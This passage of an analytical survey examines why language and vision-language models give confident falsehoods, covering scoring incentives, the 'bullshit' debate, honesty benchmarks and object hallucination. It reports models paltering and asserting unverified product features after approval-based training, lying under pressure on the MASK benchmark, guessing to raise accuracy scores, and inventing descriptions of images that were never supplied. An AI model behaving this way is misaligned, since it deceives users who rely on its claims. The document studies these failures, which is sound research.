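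Grading by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on only 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. O4-mini's accuracy was almost five points higher, but it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining. It got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%.

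Guessing maximizes the score under such grading, but it is less certain that the grading makes actual models guess. If a developer uses right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, the training directly favors guesses. Most of the tests in the survey influence models less directly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on headline scores. This is plausible, but they do not measure how strong the pressure is. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below an older model on accuracy, so although headline scores evidently influence developers' decisions, they do not dictate them.

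### Putting a price on wrong answers

An old remedy is to take points off for errors, as the American SAT used to do and some Indian entrance exams have done. The size of the penalty determines how sure a test-taker should be before answering. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence target t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

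L = t/(1 − t)

For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average if it answered, so it should abstain.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of a 95% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
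| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The examiner can get the same effect by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. At a target of 75%, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while an abstention earns 0.75.

AI researchers have penalized wrong answers before, and some recent tests, including AA-Omniscience, already do so. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should state the penalty. No single penalty suits both an invented acronym meaning, which does little harm, and an invented elevator weight limit, which could kill someone. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a cautious model and a bold one will each win under some scoring rules and lose under others. If the question states the penalty, the best policy at every penalty level is to answer only when the chance of being right is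 above the stated confidence target. Kalai and colleagues also want the well-known tests to state penalties this way, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every major leaderboard still rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. On SimpleQA this cut the wrong answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% to 9% of the questions, but also cut its correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. When the questions stated the scoring, the method improved the score of all four models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used its two attempts to choose the better answer and did not abstain.)

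The experiment shows that better scoring would stop penalizing a useful method, but not that telling a model the penalty is enough to prevent excessive guessing. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so each would have done better by leaving every question blank. They guessed too often even though they had been told the penalty. Past training may have made them prone to guessing, or they may have overestimated their chances of being right. Experiments that reward abstention during training are a better way to find out.

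The division into correct, wrong and blank is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. "Sometime in autumn" is a true and useful answer to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday, but it would be marked wrong on a test that requires a day and month. A biography with one false date is better than one with ten, yet under their definition each biography counts as a single error.

### What images should change

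Neither paper works out a prediction for multimodal training, but one follows from the argument. The theorems do not require the data to be text, and the preprint allows the training distribution to include other kinds of input. Images would then count as more data, and their effect would depend on which facts they contain.

Suppose a pretrained model is asked 1,000 typed questions about birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthdays are missing from its training text. If it guesses, it will get about 199 of those 200 wrong. Suppose its training also includes a large collection of photographs, and ten of them show gravestones, each with one of the missing birthdays. If the model learns to read and remember those dates, it will still get about 189 wrong. A model that learned to abstain on all 200 questions would make none of these errors, even without the photographs.

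Images should help more when they repeat a fact that text gives only once, or when they let the model infer a fact that would be arbitrary from text alone. A real network may need several mentions to memorize a fact, although one is enough in theory, and a captioned photograph can supply another. Photographs can also reveal a pattern. If a model has seen hundreds of beetles from one genus and all of them have red legs, it can make a good guess about the leg color of a related species that its training text barely mentions.

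Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on new information reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them. Visual instruction tuning carries a related risk. If every example pairs a question with a definite answer, the model is never trained to decline.

So far the incentive view and the grounding view predict much the same thing, but they differ on whether sentences could replace photographs. On the incentive view, telling the model several times in writing that a beetle has red legs should help as much as showing it photographs of the beetle, provided it learns the fact equally well from both. On the grounding view, the photographs should add something that the sentences do not.

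On the incentive view, a model trained on images should guess as readily as a text-only model with the same later training when neither knows the answer, because images do not change the reward for guessing. If the image-trained model abstained more often on questions about birthdays it didn't know, with the same scoring and no new information about the dates, something other than rare facts and incentives would have to explain the difference.

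## The case that language models are indifferent to truth

On the incentive view, developers could prevent many confident falsehoods by changing what they reward. Supporters of the truth-indifference view doubt that this would address the cause. They argue that a model's true and false statements come from the same process, which produces plausible text without regard to whether it is true. The idea of indifference to truth goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

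### Lying, error and bullshit

A liar has a view about what is true and tries to lead the listener away from it. Someone who makes an honest mistake tries to state the truth and fails. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that "his intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". The bullshitter pretends to be telling the truth, as a liar does, but he is hiding his indifference to it.

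Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere. The remark may well be true. A column in The Irish Times (2023) quotes Frankfurt as saying that the essence of bullshit is "not that it is false but that it is phony". Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar at least responds to the truth, while a bullshitter ignores it.

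### The argument about ChatGPT

In 2024 the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept of bullshit to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about their aims, and soft bullshit otherwise.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, meaning text produced without concern for whether it is true. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, they reflect its design, which is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. Its output is often true because true sentences are common in human writing, but this does not show concern for truth, since a student bluffing through a seminar also gets some things right.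 A rock has no concern for truth either, but ChatGPT produces text that looks like statements of fact.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are more tentative in arguing that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They point out that the people who build and use it have intentions, and suggest that its function of imitating a human speaker might itself count as an intention to pass for one. They concede that this second argument depends on disputed theories of mind.

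They reject the word "hallucination" for three main reasons. One is the familiar objection that models do not perceive anything. The word also suggests that something unusual happens when an output is false, although the model produces true and false outputs in the same way. And it encourages the wrong remedies, such as connecting the model to better sources. They object to "confabulation" too, because it also treats false outputs as exceptions.

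Producing true and false statements by the same process does not by itself make a language model indifferent to truth. A thermometer works by the same mechanism when it is right and when it is wrong, but its reading still depends on the temperature. The test for indifference to truth is whether a process's output would have been different if the facts had been different.

### Whether indifference needs a mind

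Many critics reply that only an agent can be indifferent. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* argues that only something that can regard the truth can disregard it, and Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to a system that is not an agent. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, adds that Frankfurt was morally criticizing people who pursue an ulterior motive without caring about truth. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is not bullshitting, even though the actor is indifferent to whether the lines are true.

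Fisher takes the objection further. If a model has no intentions, it may not be a speaker at all, just as wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

Fisher answers by defining a version of bullshitting that needs no mind. "Mindless bullshitting" is issuing propositional content (something that can be true or false) in response to a fact-seeking prompt, without having assessed whether it is true. This definition also excludes Routledge's actor, since nobody has asked the actor a factual question. Language Log suggests instead that chatbots produce "bullshit by proxy", which would attribute the motives to people rather than to the program.

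Fisher's definition leaves out most of the moral criticism that Routledge thinks essential. This omission matters little for explaining errors, because errors depend on how a system produces its answers, not on whether it deserves blame.

### Systems that check

By this definition, a model that only generates one word after another is always bullshitting when it answers factual questions. But Fisher argues that models need not work this way. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an incident she had never heard of. ChatGPT replied that it had happened in the summer of 1992, and that Major climbed out soaked but smiling. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Other users kept getting invented accounts, so Fisher does not treat this as proof of a lasting change,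 but it illustrates what a system that checks its answers could do.

Such a system could compare a draft with published sources and remove or flag whatever it could not confirm. It could also pass the question to a search engine or a calculator. Fisher does not require the result to be true, or even the sources to be good. A system that released only the statements it had classified as false would not be bullshitting either, since its output would depend on truth as a liar's does.

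A model can give a true answer and still be indifferent to truth. Suppose a model has no information about Adam Kalai's birthday, picks a date at random and happens to be right. It would have been just as likely to give that date if Kalai had been born on another day. A system that looks up a normally reliable biography and repeats a misprinted date gives a false answer, but it is not indifferent to truth, because it relied on evidence that usually matches the facts.

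A true statement from a speaker who doesn't care whether it is true can still be useful if the listener can check it. In the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, someone makes a remark about Monet's *Haystacks* and later admits that it was bullshit. A listener who had relied on trust alone would then have no reason to believe the remark, but one who had looked at the paintings and seen that it was true could go on believing it. Someone who asks a language model for a stranger's birthday has no comparable way to check the answer.

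Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue against proposals like Fisher's that a chatbot writes a database query the same way it writes everything else, and treats the result as more text to build on. The query may be wrong, or the chatbot may misinterpret the result. Their evidence is from 2023, when such connections often failed, and Fisher's definition allows for checks that fail. The bigger problem with her standard is that it is easy to meet. A system that looks up one unreliable website and repeats what it finds is no longer bullshitting by her definition, but it may be no more accurate than before.

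### Training for accuracy, training for approval

Another objection is that training already makes a model's output depend on truth. Routledge compares a chatbot to a compass, which responds only to the earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. A model likewise responds to patterns in text, many of which follow the facts. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. Neon Vagabond's *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, an essay on a personal website, points out that developers also train models by rewarding correct mathematics and working code.

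Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer the point about text patterns. They accept that a model may be right more often than chance, but regard this as a side effect of producing likely text. The point about rewards is harder for them to answer. If training gives an answer a lower reward because it is wrong, the finished model's behavior depends partly on which answers were true. A supporter can insist that the model still does not care about truth, but that claim is about minds and no longer predicts which errors the model will make.

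Most answers, however, can't be checked automatically. Developers often rely on people's ratings instead, and people can approve of an answer without knowing whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how training on such ratings affects a model.

### An index of indifference

Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, had earlier approached the subject through statistical analysis of text. But style alone cannot show whether a claim depends on what the model takes to be true. Liang and colleagues therefore compared two numbers for each statement. One is the model's "belief" p, the probability it gives to the statement being true when asked a multiple-choice question. The other is its claim y, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The Bullshit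 Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model presents as true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it presents as false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it presents as true.

Suppose a model gives two statements a 90% probability and two others 10%, so σ is 0.4. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r = 0.8/0.4 × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is again 0. Liang and colleagues interpret this second case as systematic lying, in which claims still depend on beliefs. If the model asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, r is 0 and the index is 1, its maximum.

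The formula does not include whether a statement is true, so a model that sincerely repeats its mistakes gets a low score. The index also fails to cover a model that answers yes to everything, although a salesperson who did that would clearly be indifferent to truth. It is undefined in that case because there are no denied statements to average.

The main experiment used Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios in a simulated shop. The customer sees only prices and asks for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant has a private list of each product's features. Liang and colleagues changed the entry for the cheapest product so that the list gave the feature as present, gave it as absent or did not mention it. They then compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that favored immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

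| Private information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before | Claimed it was present, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Before this training, the model usually expressed uncertainty when the list did not mention the feature. Afterward, it usually told the customer that the product had the feature. Llama-2-7b changed similarly. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. Strictly, this is a test of faithfulness, because the answers are judged only against the list the model was given.

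They also looked for four forms of bullshit in the wording of answers:

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent language with no substance, such as praising a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- **Paltering** uses true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, such as "studies suggest".
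- **Unverified claims** are assertions made without evidence.

Only the last of these is likely to produce confident falsehoods. In Marketplace, the training increased unverified claims by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%. Paltering also harmed customers' decisions nearly twice as much as it did before the training. All four forms also became more common on two other datasets, though by 10% or less. One was BullshitEval, which has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, and the other covered political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories.

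These counts are less reliable than the Marketplace table. A language model did the labeling. It matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance.

The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one Hicks, Humphries and Slater make. Before the feedback training, the models' claims matched their information fairly well, so next-word prediction had not made them wholly indifferent to truth. The feedback training made them much more indifferent. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that misalignment fell drastically when evaluators gave feedback only after seeing a simulated outcome of the customer's decision. If indifference varies with how the models are rewarded, the incentive view explains much of it.

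### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates accuracy, which is whether a model's belief matches the facts, from honesty, which is whether its statement matches its belief. Many tests combine the two. A model can be honest but inaccurate if it repeats a mistaken belief, or accurate but dishonest if it believes the right answer and asserts something else.

MASK has 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to stand by a falsehood the model has already produced and to continue a draft that contains one. To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two related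 questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers are inconsistent, they record no belief and do not count a lie.

They tested 30 models, the newest from early 2025. Among ten leading models, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because smaller models give consistent answers less often and so have fewer recorded beliefs to contradict.

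DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would not count as lies on MASK, because the model had no consistent answer to contradict. A model could therefore get a perfect honesty score while repeatedly inventing dates. MASK tests what models do under pressure when they have an answer, so it does not measure the many confident falsehoods they produce when they don't have one.

A "lie" on MASK also need not be a lie in Frankfurt's sense. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intention to make someone believe the statement, but they build this intention into the scenarios and do not test for it separately. A model that writes a false press statement may be following only the request, without trying to either convey the truth or conceal it. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of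 cases. So the model could usually recognize the falsehood afterward, but this does not show that the truth guided its original statement.

### More kinds of data

On the truth-indifference view, training on images does not create concern for truth, because the usual loss still trains the model to produce likely text. Like the incentive view, this view predicts that a model trained on images will guess as readily as a text-only model when it has no relevant information.

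Perception could make a model's output more accurate, as the grounding view predicts for facts that people see but seldom write down. Supporters of the truth-indifference view can accept this. The Irish Times column grants that chatbots may become "increasingly accurate" in a narrow sense, but says that they can never stop being phony. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also accept that a model can be accurate without caring about truth. They are more doubtful that new inputs would fix the problem, but their examples are databases and search engines, not training on images.

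Accuracy scores cannot test this view if it fits both greater accuracy and no change. The Bullshit Index could be a better test if researchers calculated it for text-only questions before and after image training, with the rewards unchanged. If the view is right, the model's beliefs may become more accurate, but its claims will follow them no more closely than before.

Image input weakens one argument against the word "hallucination". Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that a language model cannot misperceive because it does not perceive. But if a model receives a photograph of an empty street and describes a dog in it, it is at least reasonable to say that the model misperceived the photograph.

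## The case that images bring errors of their own

A model that accepts photographs can make mistakes that a text-only model cannot. It can misread a picture, describe something that is not in it, or recognize a face but fail to recall a fact about the person. On this view, image training may teach a model useful things, but it also creates new kinds of confident falsehood.

The best-known error that images introduce is object hallucination, in which a model describes an object that is not in the image, such as a dog in an empty street. This is a failure of faithfulness because the description doesn't match the image. It is usually also a failure of factuality, because most people who ask about a photograph want to know about the scene it shows.

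### Counting objects that are not there

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects that a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the image. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions

Suppose a model captions two photographs. The first caption mentions a table, a plate, a cup and a fork, but there is no fork in the photograph. The second mentions a dog and a ball, and both are there. One of the six objects mentioned is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 17%. One of the two captions contains an invented object, so CHAIRₛ is 50%.

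Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that how often a model is scored as inventing objects depends heavily on how the request is worded. LLaVA, an early model that used late fusion, invented objects in 33% of its captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 63% when asked for "a brief description", which produced longer answers. A model can also score well by saying very little. InstructBLIP invented objects in only 3% of its descriptions, but they averaged fewer than eight words.

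Li and colleagues devised POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. For a photograph of a dining table with a plate, a cup and a bowl, the questions cover these three objects and three absent ones. The researchers choose the absent objects at random (a giraffe), from those most common in the whole image collection (a car), or from those that usually appear alongside the objects in the picture (a fork). A model that answers yes to "Is there a fork in the image?" has probably relied on what dining tables usually have on them.

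Early models did badly even when the absent objects were chosen at random. LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the questions and was right on 54%, which implies that it said yes to about 91% of the questions about absent objects. A model that always says yes would score 50%, because yes is the right answer to half of POPE's questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a test with three absent objects for every present one, on which always saying yes would score 25%.

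### Where the invented objects come from

Models sometimes report objects that are not in a picture, partly because those objects are common or often appear with others that are there. Li and colleagues used an image collection with 80 types of object. If models invented all types equally often, the ten most common would account for about 13% of invented objects, but in four models they accounted for 42% to 55%. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. Models learn which objects go together from captioned photographs as well as from text.

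These habits can override what is in the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced an object in a picture with a different object and asked six models whether the original was there. The right answer was always no, but the models answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a related explanation, which is that models use visual detail much better when they can name it.

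Another cause is training answers that say more than the image shows. Text-only language models wrote many of the descriptions used in visual instruction tuning, and some mention things that are not in the picture. A model that learns to predict such descriptions learns to add plausible details, whether or not the image shows them. Li and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP did better because it learned from shorter answers in existing datasets. This is plausible, but InstructBLIP's own answers were also so short that they had little room for invented details.

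The encoder can also be too weak to distinguish similar objects. If it turns an orange and an orange ball into nearly the same vectors, the language model will tend to name whichever is more common in that setting.

### Questions that contradict the picture

Sometimes the user's question is misleading. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a dog surfing, about which the user asks, "What color is the ball?" There is no ball, so a model that answers "green" has accepted a false premise. The paper calls such a mismatch between image and text a modality conflict. It can concern an object, an attribute (the text calls a green apple red) or a relationship (the text says a cat is on the table when it is on the floor).

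Zhang and colleagues built 20,000 examples by having a language model rewrite ordinary questions about images so that each contained a false premise. Every model they tested, including GPT-4o, accepted the false premise in more than 40% of its answers. The models had the most trouble with false premises about relationships.

They then tried three remedies. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell from 93% to 87% with an instruction to check the image before answering, to 59% with fine-tuning on examples of correct replies, and to 34% with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct replies. But the instruction made a small Qwen model worse, and reinforcement learning made InstructBLIP give long, repetitive answers.

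These improvements came from training the same models to respond differently, so many of the original errors probably did not come from misreading the image. Text-only questions with false premises can cause the same kind of error, as when ChatGPT described John Major's fall into a pond. With a photograph, the model has evidence against the premise but often fails to use it.

### Which parts of a model matter

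In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated which design choices reduce these errors. They used an image generator to edit photographs so that the correct answer to a yes-or-no question changed, then asked models the question about both versions. A model scored only if it got both right, so random guessing would earn 25% and always saying yes would earn nothing. Some edits added objects that do not belong in the scene or removed ones that do, to test whether models assume that certain things go together. Others made small visual changes, to test whether models confuse things that look alike.

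Another 100 questions had no answer that the image could settle, such as the name of a car's owner. Six language models rated how much doubt each reply expressed, for a total of up to 100 points. These are some of the comparisons:

| Change | Habit pairs correct | Look-alike pairs correct | Doubt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6: language model enlarged from 7 to 13 billion parameters | 61.0% → 62.4% | 71.8% → 71.8% | 56.6 → 60.0 |
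| LLaVA-1.5: encoder with higher resolution | 33.7% → 34.9% | 44.6% → 47.7% | 12.4 → 11.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl: full fine-tuning after pretraining | 6.8% → 27.2% | 17.8% → 33.3% | 11.8 → 24.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 to 1.6: higher resolution and better instruction data | 34.9% → 61.0% | 47.7% → 71.8% | 11.8 → 56.6 |

A larger language model usually helped only a little, although a larger version of InstructBLIP gained more than ten points on both kinds of pair. A sharper encoder helped mainly with look-alikes. The largest gains came from improving the visual input and the training data together. But He and colleagues mostly compared existing models, and LLaVA-1.6 changed both at once, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

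More accurate models did not always score higher for expressing doubt. GPT-5 got 73% of the pairs right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60%, but on the unanswerable questions GPT-5 scored 39 for doubt and Claude scored 70. The doubt score has a weakness, since a model that hedged on everything would get a perfect score.

### Facts that models recall from a name but not from a picture

A model can also identify what is in a picture and then get a fact about it wrong. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in, with a photograph of the glacier in place of its name. They tested 14 models on 1,000 such questions each, leaving out any picture whose subject the model could not identify. They compared each late-fusion model with the text-only model it was built from, which received the name instead of the picture,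 and tested each natively multimodal model with both the picture and the name. Eleven of the 14 did worse with the picture.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, reasoning step by step | Picture, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| Pixtral-Large | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
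| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

The explanation lies in the order of processing. When a text model processes the words "Perito Moreno Glacier", its early layers add facts associated with the name, and later layers pick out the one the question asks for. In the LLaVA models, the image vectors do not clearly represent the glacier until the middle layers, after they have passed the early layers that would have added "Argentina".

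Venhoff and colleagues tested this on questions that three LLaVA models got wrong but the text-only models they were built from got right. They copied the output of the text-only model's early layers into the LLaVA model as it processed the picture. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they copied it to a random position. Gemma 3, which trained on images from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL, which had an unusually large amount of image training, identified the subject early and lost little or no accuracy.

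*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* measured gaps of 4 to 18 percentage points in five models. When asked for the spouse of the person in a photograph, models often named the person pictured. One would expect this error if identifying the person used up too many of the model's layers, leaving too few to recall the spouse.

Step-by-step reasoning helps most of these models, probably because a model can process the subject's name like any other text once it has written it down. The remaining difficulty is getting the name right. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that reason before answering. Misidentifying the subject accounted for 76% of their errors, and the models answered 85% of those questions correctly when the question included the name. So in roughly two-thirds of all errors,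 the model could supply the fact but misidentified the subject.

Min and colleagues also inserted sentences into the models' reasoning. A sentence naming a distinctive clue, such as the keys that painters traditionally give Saint Peter, raised the rate of correct identification by 13 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.

Missing knowledge still causes errors in other models and on other questions. Vo and colleagues tested four models on plants and animals. Most commonly, in 51% to 64% of cases, the model recognized the species but got the fact wrong even when the question named the species. In another 13% to 21%, naming the species fixed the answer. These studies measure accuracy, so they do not show how many failures were confident falsehoods and how many were admissions of ignorance.

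### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Models can also confidently describe images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models from late 2025 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. Instead of pointing out that the image was missing, every model on average described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers often use in testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

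The invented images also tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It often answered "normal", but overall it more often named a disease, such as melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

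Some of these answers are correct, which makes the problem harder to notice. On six widely used tests of image and video understanding, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the images.

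Ordinary training does little to prevent this. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model that ignores the image can reach almost as low a loss as one that uses it. Suppose the answer is yes for 95% of the training questions that ask whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A model that treats yes and no as equally likely has an average loss of 0.69. One that always gives yes a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.20, and one that reads every X-ray perfectly has a loss of zero. The model can therefore get most of the improvement without using the image. People also tend to ask about an image because something is visible in it, which helps explain why the invented images show disease.

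Letting models say they don't know may not be enough to prevent confident errors. *Seeing without Looking* gave five models an explicit "unknown" option, and none of them chose it when there was no image, even though two of them chose it about 80% of the time when the image was covered in heavy noise.

Asadi and colleagues attribute the effect to joint training on images and text. They are probably right, since a model learns to answer questions about pictures from examples that always include a picture. But they did not ask text-only versions of the same models the same questions, so they have not measured how much the image training contributed.

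### Easy questions that leading models get wrong

The newest models still make visual errors that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, 316 of them with images. One image question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. At least three of four people had to solve the original question in each group, and at least one AI model had to fail it.

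The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Many wrong answers were nearly right, such as a count that was off by one.

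Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, and 58% of the questions had images, so the 73% does not estimate how often vision causes errors in everyday use. But the results still show a weakness, because the visual questions were the easiest for people and the hardest for models. Reasoning also helped much less with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistent success fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. A model that has miscounted the mugs cannot easily correct the number by reasoning for longer. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about things that people see easily, also found consistent weaknesses.

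Most of the wrong answers were confident. A language model reviewed one failure per question for each model and found hedging in 19% of them, while a second reviewer found it in 13%. Claude models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear which models hedge more when they are wrong than when they are right.

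### How far better training can reduce these errors

Supporters of multimodal training can reply that these errors all concern images, real or imaginary, so they do not show that image training makes a model less reliable on text-only questions.

Supporters can also point out that visual errors are becoming rarer. On the visual part of Humanity's First Exam, the score for consistent success rose from 31% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62% for Fable 5.2, and from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Accepting images may always allow some new errors, but they need not stay as frequent as they are now.

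Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reduce object hallucination by changing how developers choose good answers for training. Developers often use another language model to judge which of two answers a model should learn to prefer, but style can sway these judges. When the researchers changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" in 96 answers without changing the claims, all three judges they tested gave higher scores. A LLaVA model trained on a judge's preferences then hedged 2.3 times as often. If confidence is defined by wording, this would make some of the model's falsehoods less confident without making it better at identifying which claims were doubtful.

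Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal activity into a limited number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They divided the features into those for images only, those for text only (such as hedging) and those that both can activate (such as "zebra"). An answer's grounding score is

shared features activated by both the answer and the image / shared features activated by the answer

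If an answer activates 20 shared features and the image activates 15 of them, the score is 0.75. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one. The table gives the share of captions with at least one invented object:

| Model | Before preference training | Trained on a judge's preferences | Trained on grounding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.8% | 52.0% | 29.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 58.2% | 49.6% | 36.6% |
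| InternVL3-8B | 34.4% | 38.0% | 29.8% |

The LLaVA models may have improved partly by saying less. On another test, the smaller model mentioned 48.0% of the objects in the images, down from 51.8%. When the researchers built the pairs from the model's own answers, it mentioned 51.0%, and 33.4% of its captions contained something invented, still far below the original 60.8%. Saying less therefore cannot explain most of the gain.

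InternVL3, the newest of the three models, improved least. The researchers also tested the method mainly on whether objects are present, so it may do little to reduce the miscounts and misjudged positions that cause most of the visual errors on Humanity's First Exam.

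## How factual reliability is measured and how current models score

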